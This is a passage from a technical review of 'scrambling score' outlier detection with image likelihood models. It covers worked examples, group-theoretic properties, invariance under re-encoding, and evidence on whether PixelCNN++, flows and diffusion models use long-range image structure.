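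For an AB image, swapping the patches changes the layout probability from 0.7 to 0.1. The score is $\ln 0.7-\ln 0.1=\ln 7$, or 1.95 nats. It is −1.95 for a BA image and zero for AA and BB. The average over the inliers is

$$0.7\times1.95-0.1\times1.95=1.17\ \text{nats},$$

which is $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p\circ T)$ for this model. The texture cost appears nowhere in the calculation.

Now suppose that texture adds 3,000 nats to an inlier's negative log-likelihood but only 1,000 to an outlier's, because the outliers are plainer images. Each outlier consists of two patches that the model treats as the same type.

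| Image | Log-likelihood | After swapping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier, AB | −3,000.36 | −3,002.30 | 1.95 |
| Inlier, BA | −3,002.30 | −3,000.36 | −1.95 |
| Inlier, AA or BB | −3,002.30 | −3,002.30 | 0 |
| Outlier, AA or BB | −1,002.30 | −1,002.30 | 0 |

Every outlier's log-likelihood is about 2,000 nats higher than every inlier's, so plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0. Under the scrambling score, 70% of the inliers rank above the outliers, 20% tie with them and 10% rank below. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.8.

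This detector is imperfect even though the model of the inliers is exact and the textures cancel completely. With only two patches, three inliers in ten have an unusual layout. If the four layouts were equally common among the outliers, the AUROC would fall to 0.725. It would be 0.86 if the outliers were inliers with their patches swapped, which is the task for which the score is optimal.

The example also shows that the texture terms must cancel almost exactly. If swapping the patches changed the texture term by even 10 nats, it would hide the layout difference of 1.95 nats. Real images offer a larger margin. In the PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, wider context improved the log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 277 nats per image. This suggests that the method could still work with an imbalance of a few dozen nats between an image and its scrambled copy,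 although the figure is not itself a scrambling score.

### Stirring as a group

The seven transformations used in stirring and the identity, which leaves the image unchanged, form a group $G$, because applying any two of these eight in succession gives one of the eight, and the inverse of each is also one of the eight. The stirring score therefore has some properties that a sum over an arbitrary set of transformations would lack.

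Adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ brings the identity into the sum:

$$S(x)=7\log p(x)-\sum_{T}\log p(Tx)=8\log p(x)-\sum_{g\in G}\log p(gx).$$

The last sum runs over all eight orientations of the picture. Turning the picture first only changes the order in which they appear, so the sum has the same value for $x$ and for any turned copy $gx$. Subtracting the two scores gives

$$S(x)-S(gx)=8\,[\log p(x)-\log p(gx)].$$

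The scrambling score measures an image's log-likelihood against the average over its own eight orientations, so the scores of the eight orientations add up to zero. Among the orientations of one picture, the score produces the same ranking as plain log-likelihood, with all the gaps multiplied by eight. The rankings can differ only when comparing different pictures, because each picture has its own average.

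The invented frog photograph has a log-likelihood of −6,640, and its seven copies average −6,725. The average over all eight orientations is −6,714.4. The original is 74.4 above that average, and 8 × 74.4 again gives the score of 595. If the upside-down copy has a log-likelihood of −6,730, its score is −125. The two scores differ by 720, eight times the difference of 90 between the log-likelihoods. The detector would treat the upside-down frog as more of an outlier than the house number, which scored 70 in the same example.

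The nine derangements used in shaking do not form a group, even with the identity included. For example, applying the derangement BC / DA and then swapping the left and right halves gives CB / AD, in which only B and D are back in their original places. The sum over the copies therefore changes when the starting image is itself a shaken copy. The KL formulas still hold for shaking, because they apply to each transformation separately.

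Group structure also connects stirring to an older branch of statistics. A permutation test, for example, checks whether the order of some data matters by comparing a statistic of the data with its values after reordering. Koning (2023), in *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values*, treats the general problem of testing whether a distribution is unchanged by a group of transformations. The central quantity is the density of the data under the alternative hypothesis, divided by its average over the orbit, which is the set of all versions that the group can produce. Lehmann and Stein built the most powerful test on this ratio in 1949. For stirring, the ratio is

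$$R(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\frac18\sum_{g\in G}p(gx)}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, $R$ is the best score for distinguishing inliers from randomly reoriented inliers. Stirring instead averages the logarithms, so $S(x)/8$ is $\log p(x)$ minus the mean of the eight values of $\log p(gx)$. The mean of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the mean, so $S(x)/8$ is at least $\log R(x)$.

The stirring score and the ratio can rank images in opposite orders. Suppose a photograph's mirror image is only 1 nat less likely than the original, while its other six copies are each 100 nats less likely, giving a stirring score of 601. A second image has seven copies that are each 10 nats less likely, so it scores 70. The ratio ranks the second image higher, with $\log R$ at 2.08 against 1.77, because the average in its denominator depends almost entirely on the most likely copies. Many ordinary photographs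 resemble the first image, since a mirrored frog, for example, is as plausible as the original. Such a symmetry makes only one of the seven terms in the stirring score small.

The ratio $R$ also can't exceed 8, and $\log R$ can't exceed 2.08, because the original is one of the eight images in the average. The p-value of a permutation test has a similar limit. It is the share of arrangements, including the original, that do at least as well as the original, so with eight orientations it can't be lower than 1/8. The stirring score has no such limit and can use the size of the drop in log-likelihood, but it has no built-in error guarantee.

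### The choice of encoding

Le Lan and Dinh raise an objection to any detector based on probability density. A density measures probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on the numbers that encode the data. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes $x$ as $z=f(x)$, the new density is

$$p_Z(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

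Re-encoding the same data can reverse which of two points ranks as more typical. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022), a particle physics paper, re-encodes a standard Gaussian variable $x$ as $e^{-x}$. The density at $x=0$ stays at 0.40, but the density at $x=1$ rises from 0.24 to 0.66, making $x=1$ the more typical point.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an outlier should depend on the thing itself, not on how it is encoded. They propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an outlier detector should identify the same outliers under every continuous, invertible re-encoding. Density does not satisfy this principle. They prove that a re-encoding that changes only one coordinate can give the points almost any chosen densities. Another re-encoding makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, so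 it can't be used to rank points. They also show that a re-encoding can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The objection is weaker if inliers and outliers never overlap. A density of zero stays zero under a smooth re-encoding, so a perfect model would still reject every outlier. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider it natural to assume no overlap between images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical, because any Gaussian noise in the images makes both densities positive everywhere.

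Likelihood ratios don't have this problem, because re-encoding the data multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor at any given point, and the factor cancels. Kasieczka and colleagues tested this with two-dimensional Gaussian data. An autoencoder and a normalizing flow detected the anomalies reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after one change of coordinates, and after another they systematically discarded the anomalies. A classifier that estimated a likelihood ratio performed equally well in all three coordinate systems.

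The scrambling score is a likelihood ratio, but it evaluates one density at two different points, $x$ and $Tx$, where the factors may differ. Whether it survives re-encoding therefore depends on the function. Suppose that the same invertible function $\varphi$ re-encodes every pixel, as when software changes the brightness curve or converts red, green and blue values to another colour system. Then

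$$\log p_Z(f(x))=\log p_X(x)-\sum_i\log|\det\varphi'(x_i)|,$$

where the sum runs over the pixels. The scrambled copy has the same pixels in a different order, so its sum is the same. It also makes no difference whether the scrambling comes before or after the re-encoding. The correction cancels, and the score is unchanged.

The scrambling score has an advantage over plain likelihood because it stays the same when we replace each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with its square root. This replacement brightens the dark areas of an image and changes its log-likelihood. For a dark 32×32 image with all its values near 0.04, the log-likelihood falls by about 2,815 nats. For a bright one with values near 0.64, it rises by about 1,444 nats. The difference between the two log-likelihoods therefore shifts by about 4,259 nats, roughly twice the amount by which the log-likelihood of house numbers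 exceeds that of CIFAR-10 images in the PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh.

The change in log-likelihood depends on the encoding when the encoding treats different parts of the image differently. Suppose the encoding takes the square root of pixel values in only the top half of each image, and a photograph shows a bright sky (0.64) over dark ground (0.04). Turning the photograph upside down before re-encoding puts the dark half where the square root applies. The difference between the two new log-densities is then 2,129 nats larger than in the original encoding, even though the photograph and its copy are the same as before. Anyone who knows the encoding can calculate this correction and remove it. Rearranging the re-encoded numbers directly would be worse, because the copy would no longer correspond to the rearranged photograph. This also happens with encodings that mix pixels together,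 such as the frequency values in a JPEG file. Le Lan and Dinh's objection therefore applies to the scrambling score too if re-encodings in general are allowed.

Even the invariance to pixel-by-pixel changes applies only to a fixed model whose density is converted to the new encoding. A network trained from scratch on the re-encoded images would probably learn a slightly different distribution. Kasieczka and colleagues make a similar point about likelihood ratios, whose estimates can depend on a sensible choice of coordinates even though the ratios themselves do not.

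The objection takes a different form for PixelCNN++, which assigns probabilities, not densities, to whole-number pixel values. Relabelling the 256 intensities leaves every probability unchanged, but Le Lan and Dinh note that such probabilities depend on an earlier choice of which inputs count as the same. Umapathi and colleagues loaded all their images with 256 levels per colour and resized them to 32×32 pixels. Using fewer levels or a smaller size would merge images that the model now treats as distinct, and the probability of each merged image would be the sum of theirs. The ratio between two such sums generally differs from the ratio between the original probabilities, so the scrambling score would change too.

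## Whether image models use long-range structure

The scrambling score works only if the model's likelihood depends on an image's layout. If a model predicted each pixel only from its closest neighbours, turning a face upside down or swapping its halves would change the log-likelihood only by altering edges and shading. There would then be no reason to expect inliers to score higher than outliers. Experiments on PixelCNN++ suggest that layout affects its likelihoods, but several results on normalizing flows seem to suggest the opposite for those models.

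### Removing layers from PixelCNN++

PixelCNN++ processes an image at several resolutions. Its outermost layers work on the full 32×32 grid. The network then halves the grid's width and height several times and enlarges it again in the same steps. The standard model goes down to 8×8, and Umapathi and colleagues added a 4×4 level. Each level has one block of layers on the way down and another on the way back up. A shortcut connection links the two blocks, so fine detail can bypass the lower resolutions.

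All the filters are three positions wide, but one position on a coarse grid covers a larger part of the image.

| Level | Width of one position (pixels) | Width of one filter (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1 | 3 |
| 16×16 | 2 | 6 |
| 8×8 | 4 | 12 |
| 4×4 | 8 | 24 |

At the innermost level, a single filter spans three quarters of the image. At every level, stacked layers reach further than a single filter, so the network has no sharp division between local and long-range parts.

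Umapathi and colleagues trained this model on CIFAR-10 and removed levels from the inside outwards: first the 4×4 level, then the 8×8 level as well, and finally the 16×16 level too. They could not remove the 32×32 level, because almost nothing of the network would have remained. Nor could they remove a middle level alone, so they worked out its contribution by subtraction. If $D_K$ is the fall in log-likelihood after removing every level up to $K\times K$, the contributions are

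$$c_4=\frac{D_4}{D_{16}},\qquad c_8=\frac{D_8-D_4}{D_{16}},\qquad c_{16}=\frac{D_{16}-D_8}{D_{16}}.$$

For house numbers, $c_4$ was almost zero, and nearly all of the loss came from removing the 8×8 and 16×16 levels. For CIFAR-10 test images, removing the 4×4 level alone had a noticeable effect.

In a second experiment, they removed the short-cut connections one level at a time and divided each fall in likelihood by the fall after removing all four. The outermost connections mattered most for both kinds of image, by a wide margin. The innermost ones again mattered more for CIFAR-10 than for house numbers. As the likelihoods fell, the model's pixel predictions became less accurate and more spread out.

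Umapathi and colleagues divided by $D_{16}$ separately for inliers and outliers, so the three contributions add up to 1 in each group, however much likelihood the group lost in total. Suppose removing all three levels lowers the log-likelihood by 1,000 nats for inliers and 5,000 for house numbers, and removing only the innermost (4×4) level lowers it by 100 nats for each group. The innermost level then contributes 10% for inliers and 2% for house numbers, although both lost the same amount. Umapathi and colleagues conclude that removing the long-range parts of the network changes likelihoods more for inliers than for outliers. Their figures support this only for changes measured relative to each group's total drop, whereas the scrambling score depends on absolute differences.

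They also don't mention retraining the model after removing layers. The remaining layers had learned to work with input from the missing ones, so part of each fall may come from this disruption rather than from the loss of long-range information. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh avoid both problems because they trained their restricted model separately and reported absolute values. They used a different PixelCNN, which also benefited from wider context on CIFAR-10 but not on house numbers.

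### Upright and inverted images

The test with upside-down faces and traffic signs changes the images but not the network. Umapathi and colleagues plot the log-likelihood of each inverted image against that of its upright original, and the log-likelihood drops for faces but not for signs. They don't report the average drop or its spread, so the plot shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

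Inversion keeps all the pixel values and creates no new edges, so the drop for faces must have another cause. Reversed shading may explain part of it, because even a purely local model could learn the usual direction of shading. Repeating the test with a model that sees only a few pixels in each direction would show how much of the drop comes from local cues.

The result for traffic signs could also be due to their shape. Many signs are round or nearly symmetrical, so turning them upside down changes them less than it changes a face. If inversion left the distribution of signs unchanged, the average change in log-likelihood would be zero even under a model that made full use of layout. A model trained on traffic signs would be a useful control. If it also gave upright and inverted signs equal likelihoods, their symmetry would be enough to explain the original result.

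Umapathi and colleagues ran a similar test on a model trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The model gave most inverted images about the same likelihood as upright ones, probably because 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9. Rotating the images by 90° clearly lowered their likelihood, so the model had learned something about orientation that the inversion test did not reveal.

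### What normalizing flows learn

The main evidence that flows don't use long-range structure comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They argue that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and a way of turning almost any structured image into noise. Most of their experiments use RealNVP, which predates Glow and has the same main component, the coupling layer.

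A coupling layer splits its input into two parts. It keeps $x_{\text{keep}}$ as it is and uses it to change the other part:

$$y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{keep}})\big)\,e^{s(x_{\text{keep}})}.$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The layer adds the sum of its $s$ values to the log-likelihood, so large scales increase it. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and the Gaussian density of the noise is lower for large values. A large $s$ therefore raises the log-likelihood overall only where $-t$ accurately predicts $x_{\text{change}}$.

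A simplified case, in which a layer's output is the final noise, shows how much log-likelihood the layer gains by predicting pixels more accurately. If the typical prediction error is $\sigma$, the best scale factor is $e^s=1/\sigma$, and halving the error adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, per value. A layer that changes half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would gain about 1,065 nats by halving its error. It gains just as much on an outlier if it predicts the outlier's pixels equally well.

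A RealNVP layer usually splits the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel it changes is next to pixels it leaves unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two such layers on Fashion-MNIST and gave it MNIST digits. The model easily predicted the digits' hidden pixels, and its scales were largest in the background and other uniformly coloured areas. In a larger model, a digit's outline was still recognisable in the noise the flow produced from it.

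Kirichenko and colleagues then prevented the layers from predicting pixels from their neighbours by having each layer change the whole top or bottom half of the image, using only the other half. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly. The next two layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits, although a model trained on clothes cannot have learned to predict the top of a digit from its bottom. The researchers explain that the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. They call this co-adaptation, and it lets a flow achieve high likelihood without learning how the parts of an image normally fit together.

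Two changes to the architecture made such shortcuts harder. A "cycle mask" divides the image into quarters and predicts each from the one before, so information from a quarter has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that same quarter. A bottleneck forces the network that computes $s$ and $t$ to compress its input into a few numbers.

| Version of RealNVP | Trained on Fashion-MNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
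|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Outliers more likely | Outliers more likely |
| Top and bottom halves | Outliers more likely on average, but by less | Outliers more likely on average, but by less |
| Cycle mask | Inliers more likely on average | Outliers slightly more likely |
| Narrow bottleneck | Inliers much more likely | Outliers slightly more likely |

Outlier detection also depends on the model's input. A RealNVP trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels had an AUROC of 0.06 for detecting SVHN images as outliers. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained it instead on features from an image classifier, which describe a picture's content more than its individual pixels, the AUROC rose to 0.73.

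These experiments explain why local information dominates a flow's likelihood, but another experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that layout also has some effect. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through a flow trained on CelebA, replaced the noise for a 10×10-pixel square in the centre with new noise, and ran the flow backwards. The resulting images had a face in the square, even when the original was a house number or a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the face matched its surroundings to some extent. So the flow had learned what belongs in the middle of a portrait. A flow uses the same function to generate images and to compute their density, so what it learned should also affect its likelihoods, though the experiment does not measure by how much.

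Flows have the capacity to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of SVHN images, it separated the two clearly. But it still gave celebrity faces, which it had not been trained to reject, about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images.

English, Kirchler and Lippert (2023), in *MixerFlow*, measured how much flows depend on related pixels being close together. They rearranged the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same way and trained new models on the result. The "local" version moved 4×4-pixel patches around and reordered the pixels inside each patch, while the "global" version shuffled all the pixels of the image. They compared Glow with their own model, MixerFlow, which processes patches without assuming that neighbouring pixels are related. A fixed rearrangement loses no information, so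 a sufficiently flexible model could learn to undo it and reach the original likelihood.

| Bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 | Original images | Local shuffling | Global shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 3.51 | 4.06 | 5.18 |
| MixerFlow | 3.46 | 3.49 | 4.09 |

Glow did 1.67 bits per dimension worse under global shuffling, even though the version for shuffled images had four times as many parameters as the original. Shuffling preserved all the dependencies between pixels, but most now linked distant positions, and Glow could use them much less well. MixerFlow did only 0.63 bits worse, so the bias towards neighbouring pixels depends partly on architecture and varies between flows. This experiment shuffled the training images as well, whereas the scrambling score rearranges only the test images. A MixerFlow trained on ordinary photographs could still give lower likelihoods to scrambled ones.

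### Shuffled patches

Voleti and colleagues came closer to testing the scrambling score itself. They trained their flows on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then cut the test images into square patches and shuffled the patches at random. They measured how much the shuffled images differed from normal photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images using features from an image classifier and is low when the collections are similar. The last column below gives the share of the 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels that are separated by a cut.

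| Patch size (pixels) | FID from the training images | Adjacent pairs across a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (unshuffled) | 3.15 | 0% |
| 16×16 | 33.06 | 3% |
| 8×8 | 101.36 | 10% |
| 4×4 | 235.22 | 23% |
| 2×2 | 299.99 | 48% |
| 1×1 | 340.42 | 100% |

Shuffling the four quarters of each image multiplied the FID by ten, and shuffling sixteen smaller patches multiplied it by more than thirty. Yet images shuffled in large patches still had likelihoods close to those of the unshuffled images. Voleti and colleagues take this as evidence that flows encode an image's visual appearance and not its meaning.

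This appears to count against shaking, which also moves 16×16 patches. However, shaking differs slightly from random shuffling because it uses only derangements, which move every patch. If all 24 arrangements of four quarters are equally likely, 15 leave at least one quarter in place, including one that leaves the whole image unchanged, so random shuffling disturbs the layout less on average.

Voleti and colleagues report the likelihoods only as a plot. Voleti's doctoral thesis, *Conditional Generative Modeling for Images, 3D Animations, and Video* (2023), includes the same test and describes the plot as a histogram for each set of images. Histograms show whether the likelihoods of the shuffled images as a group overlap with those of the originals, but not how much shuffling lowered the likelihood of any one image.

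### Comparing each image with its own copy

The log-likelihoods of different photographs vary widely, because a detailed picture of leaves is much harder to predict than a plane against a clear sky. The leaves are still hard to predict after scrambling and the sky is still easy. Comparing each image with its own copy removes most of this variation. If originals and copies both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its copy's, the differences have a standard deviation of

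$$\sigma_D=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

Suppose that the log-likelihoods of photographs have a standard deviation of 1,000 nats, and that scrambling lowers them by 85 nats on average, where the drop has a standard deviation of 50 nats. (These numbers are invented, and they imply a correlation of about 0.999 between the log-likelihoods of originals and their scrambled copies.) The average drop is only 0.04 bits per dimension, so histograms of the two sets of log-likelihoods would look almost identical. If all the values are Gaussian, a random original has a higher likelihood than its own scrambled copy in about 96% of cases, but a higher likelihood than a different image's scrambled copy in only 52%.

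A shift that nearly disappears in an unpaired comparison can therefore be reliable in a paired one. This reconciles the findings of Voleti and colleagues with those of Umapathi and colleagues, who found that scrambling also improved detection with Glow, though less than with PixelCNN++. The flows in Voleti and colleagues' study may still not have had a reliable drop, because their histograms would look much the same if the differences averaged zero.

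The mean of each histogram would have helped, because the difference between the means equals the average change per image. But only paired data can give the spread of those changes, which determines whether the score is useful for a single image. If the log-likelihood fell by 5 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 50, the mean drop would be ten standard errors above zero over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, but the likelihood would fall for only 54% of them.

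To settle the question for a given model, researchers would need the log-likelihood of every test image, inlier or outlier, and of each of its scrambled copies. They could then report the mean and spread of the differences in nats, without dividing by each group's total. A large, consistent drop for inliers would not be enough if the log-likelihood of house numbers fell by the same amount.

Such a test also has to rule out the seams that shaking creates as the cause of the drop in log-likelihood. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from those above it and to its left, so after the quarters of an image are rearranged, 63 pixels along the midlines have a neighbour from the wrong part of the picture. These pixels contain 189 colour values. If the log-likelihood of each value fell by 1 nat, the total drop would be 189 nats, about two thirds of the 277 nats that the PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh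 gained from wider context. Seams may also be more abrupt in a varied photograph than in a house number on a plain background, so inliers could have the larger drop even if the model made no use of layout.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a control for this problem in image classifiers. The researchers shuffled the patches of an image, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the cuts, and laid them over the unshuffled original. The resulting image had similar seams but kept the original layout. Classifiers did worse on fully shuffled images than on these controls, so seams alone did not explain the worse performance. For a 32×32 image cut into quarters, the strips would cover 124 of the 1,024 pixels. The overlay changes which colours occur in the image, so it can't replace a transformation used in the score, but it would give a rough estimate of how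 much of the drop in log-likelihood comes from seams.

### Newer image models

Recent flows can use much more of the image than a small convolutional filter can. TarFlow, which revived interest in flows in 2025, cuts an image into patches and uses a transformer to process each patch based on all the preceding ones. The direction of processing alternates from layer to layer, according to *Image Generation Models*. TarFlow's successor, STARFlow, puts most of its capacity into one deep block of this kind, according to *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026). But access to long-range structure does not guarantee a large effect on the likelihood. The full PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh also had access to distant pixels and gained little from them.

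Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and whether they use long-range structure seems to depend on how much noise remains. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) examined models that draw simple objects at requested locations. At low noise, all of them cleaned up each pixel using only its surroundings. At high noise, some models' output near one requested location also depended on other, distant requested locations. The usual likelihood bound for a diffusion model adds up its errors over all noise levels, so a scrambling score based on that bound might get most of its information about layout from the highest noise levels.

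Sensitivity inside a network is weaker evidence that a model uses long-range structure than a change in likelihood is. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) measured how strongly different layers respond to visual illusions. Shuffling the pixels within the relevant region reduced the effect size in one middle layer from 0.66 to 0.21, so that layer depended on spatial arrangement. The effect did not shrink in a deep layer of the encoder, which suggests that layer responded to local texture and contrast. The internal response to the illusion did not change the output pixels in any of the models, so a layer can respond to an arrangement that has no visible effect on the model's predictions.

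*Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that a few global variables, such as a person's age and pose, carry most long-range dependencies, and that the remaining variation is mostly local. This resembles the separation that Umapathi and colleagues assume for the scrambling score, but the paper does not measure whether existing models learn it.

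*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) covers 16 image models and 9 video models. For each pair of original and modified images, it subtracts the original's loss from the modified version's at every position, averages the differences over noise levels and random noise, and maps where the loss rises or falls. Similar maps for shaken images, with each patch matched to its original position, would show whether the loss rises only along the seams between patches or throughout the patches that moved.

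## Which transformations work, and on which images

Even if a model uses long-range structure, the scrambling score is useful only when the transformation disrupts that structure in inliers and preserves the relations between neighbouring pixels. Shuffling all the pixels fails because it also destroys those relations. Leaving the image unchanged preserves them but doesn't disrupt the long-range structure, so every image scores zero.

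*Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar trade-off for a detector that learns its own transformations. The transformed copies should keep relevant information about the original but differ from one another. A transformation that gives the same output for every input loses that information, while transformations that change nothing produce identical copies. Qiu and colleagues designed their method for time series and tables, where it is often unclear which transformations are useful. For images, they expected no gain over hand-picked transformations such as rotations.

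### Symmetric inliers

Rotation disturbs the layout of some subjects but not others. An upside-down face is not a plausible portrait, but some digits still look like digits upside down. This is probably why turning house numbers upside down had so little effect on their likelihood under the model trained on SVHN.

*Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a rotated digit still looks like a digit. The researchers rotated the 60,000 MNIST training digits by 90°, 180° and 270°, and kept a rotated copy only if a classifier assigned it to some digit class with a confidence of at least 0.9999. This gave them 82,483 images including the originals, so about one in eight of the 180,000 rotated copies passed.

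Handwriting causes a second problem. With models trained on MNIST digits or EMNIST letters, the likelihoods of original and stirred inliers largely overlapped. Symmetry probably isn't the whole reason, because stirring includes quarter turns, and most digits turned on their side are no longer digits. Umapathi and colleagues think the strokes are too easy to predict. A model that has learned how edges and curves continue on a black background can predict them in any direction. They did not find this overlap with Fashion-MNIST or photographs of hand signs, both of which are more complex.

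This result led them to add shaking, which cuts strokes apart. But stirring can still detect outliers when original and stirred inliers overlap, because the outliers only need to score lower than the inliers. Stirring detected outliers almost perfectly on most pairs of greyscale datasets, although the lower-tail cutoff contributed to those results.

Photographs of the retina are also symmetric. They are round, with several axes of symmetry, and Umapathi and colleagues expected them to be difficult, especially for stirring. Stirring and shaking both detected outliers at least as well as plain likelihood. However, the other images in this test were chest X-rays, which look very different from retinas, so the test was probably easy.

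Symmetry is mainly a problem when the inliers have it, as Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) showed with a different kind of detector in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*. They train a classifier on transformed inliers to recognise which transformation was applied to each image. If the classifier does this less reliably on transformed copies of a new image than on copies of inliers, the new image is probably an outlier. In a small test, they used only two transformations, mirroring a digit and leaving it unchanged.

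| Inliers | Outliers | Transformation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Mirror reflection | 0.957 |
| 8 | 3 | Mirror reflection | 0.646 |
| 8 | 3 | Shift by 7 pixels | 0.919 |

A mirrored 8 looks like any other 8, so the classifier could learn little from the 8s. The scrambling score should behave similarly. With a model trained on 3s, mirroring a 3 should lower its likelihood, while mirroring an 8 changes little and gives a score near zero. If the 8s are the inliers, they still score near zero, and there is no reason to expect the 3s to score reliably lower.

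A shift solved the problem for the 8s. An ordinary shift is not bijective, because it pushes pixels off the edge of the image, but shaking includes a bijective version. Swapping the top and bottom halves moves every row down by 16 places, with rows that fall off the bottom returning at the top.

### Mirror reflection of photographs

Most photographs are about as plausible when mirrored. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured the difference by training a network to tell photographs from their mirror images. On Instagram pictures of people, the network was right 80% of the time, or 74% after the researchers removed pictures containing text. Apart from text, it relied on details such as shirt collars, watches and the way people hold their phones. A network trained on portraits reached 81%, partly, it seems, because more people part their hair on one side than the other.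 But on a general collection of photographs from Flickr, the Instagram networks were right only 55% to 59% of the time.

These accuracies set a lower limit on how much mirror reflection can contribute to the score. If a classifier is right with probability $a$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the log-likelihood under an exact model of the same photographs would fall by an average of at least $2(2a-1)^2$ nats when they are mirrored. That is 0.72 nats for an accuracy of 80% and 0.02 nats for 55%. The true drop could be much larger, but the classifier results are not evidence that it is. Lin and colleagues also used images 512 pixels wide, and shirt buttons and watches would barely be visible at 32×32.

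Experiments with generative adversarial networks (GANs) support the same conclusion. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. *Negative Data Augmentation* (Sinha, Ayush et al., 2021) transformed real CIFAR-10 images and gave them to the discriminator either as extra real images or as extra fakes. Without transformed images, the generator had an FID of 18.64 (lower is better).

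| Transformed copies | FID, used as real images | FID, used as fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored at random | 16.65 | 124.32 |
| Cut up and shuffled | 98.09 | 12.61 |

Mirrored photographs worked well when used as real images and very badly when used as fakes, and shuffled photographs showed the opposite pattern. The mirror term is therefore probably the weakest of the seven terms in the stirring score for a model trained on photographs.

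It vanishes altogether if the training set contained a mirrored copy of every image and the model learned to give both versions the same likelihood. The other six terms then form three equal pairs, because each rotated copy has the same likelihood as its mirror image. If $R_a$ is a rotation by $a$ degrees, the score becomes

$$S(x)=2\big[3\log p(x)-\log p(R_{90}x)-\log p(R_{180}x)-\log p(R_{270}x)\big].$$

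This is twice the score from the three rotations alone, so four evaluations of the model would give the same ranking as eight. Umapathi and colleagues do not mention training their models on mirrored images.

They do point out that stirring produced a larger total change in log-likelihood than any single rotation. But a sum of seven mostly positive drops is bound to be larger than one of them. Detection improves only if the gap between inliers and outliers grows faster than the spread of the scores. If all $n$ terms have the same gap and the same spread, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the sum improves the ratio of gap to spread by a factor of

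$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

With seven terms, the factor is 1.32 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.05 for a correlation of 0.9. The main benefit of using several transformations may therefore be protection against symmetric images.

### The size of the pieces

Umapathi and colleagues also tried cutting images into four vertical or horizontal strips, which they call slats, and into a 4×4 grid of squares. In the table, a "new" pair is two pixels that become neighbours only after the rearrangement. Some pieces stay next to each other when they move, so on average there are fewer new pairs than pairs that lie across a cut.

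| Pieces | Size in pixels | Adjacent pairs across a cut | New pairs, on average | Arrangements used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves | 16×32 | 32 | 32 | 1 for each direction |
| Four quarters | 16×16 | 64 | 50 | 9 |
| Four slats | 8×32 | 96 | 68 | 9 for each direction |
| Sixteen squares | 8×8 | 192 | about 180 | 20, chosen at random |

Larger pieces usually gave better detection. AUROC was up to about 15% lower with the sixteen squares than with the slats, and the drop was largest on LSUN, a collection of classroom photographs. Sinha and colleagues also got their best results with four quarters when they used shuffled images as fakes. Swapping halves has no separate detection result because shaking already includes both swaps.

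Umapathi and colleagues suggest that the position of the objects matters. Faces in CelebA are always in the middle, so a cut through the centre always divides them the same way. The objects in CIFAR-10 and LSUN vary and can be anywhere in the image. Shaking cuts a frog in the middle into four, but it moves a frog that fits inside one quarter to another quarter intact, and the result may still be a plausible picture of a frog. Two equally typical photographs can therefore have very different scores. Smaller pieces make such differences more likely, which would explain the result for the sixteen squares. Rotation turns a frog upside down wherever it is, which may be why stirring worked better than shaking on these two datasets.

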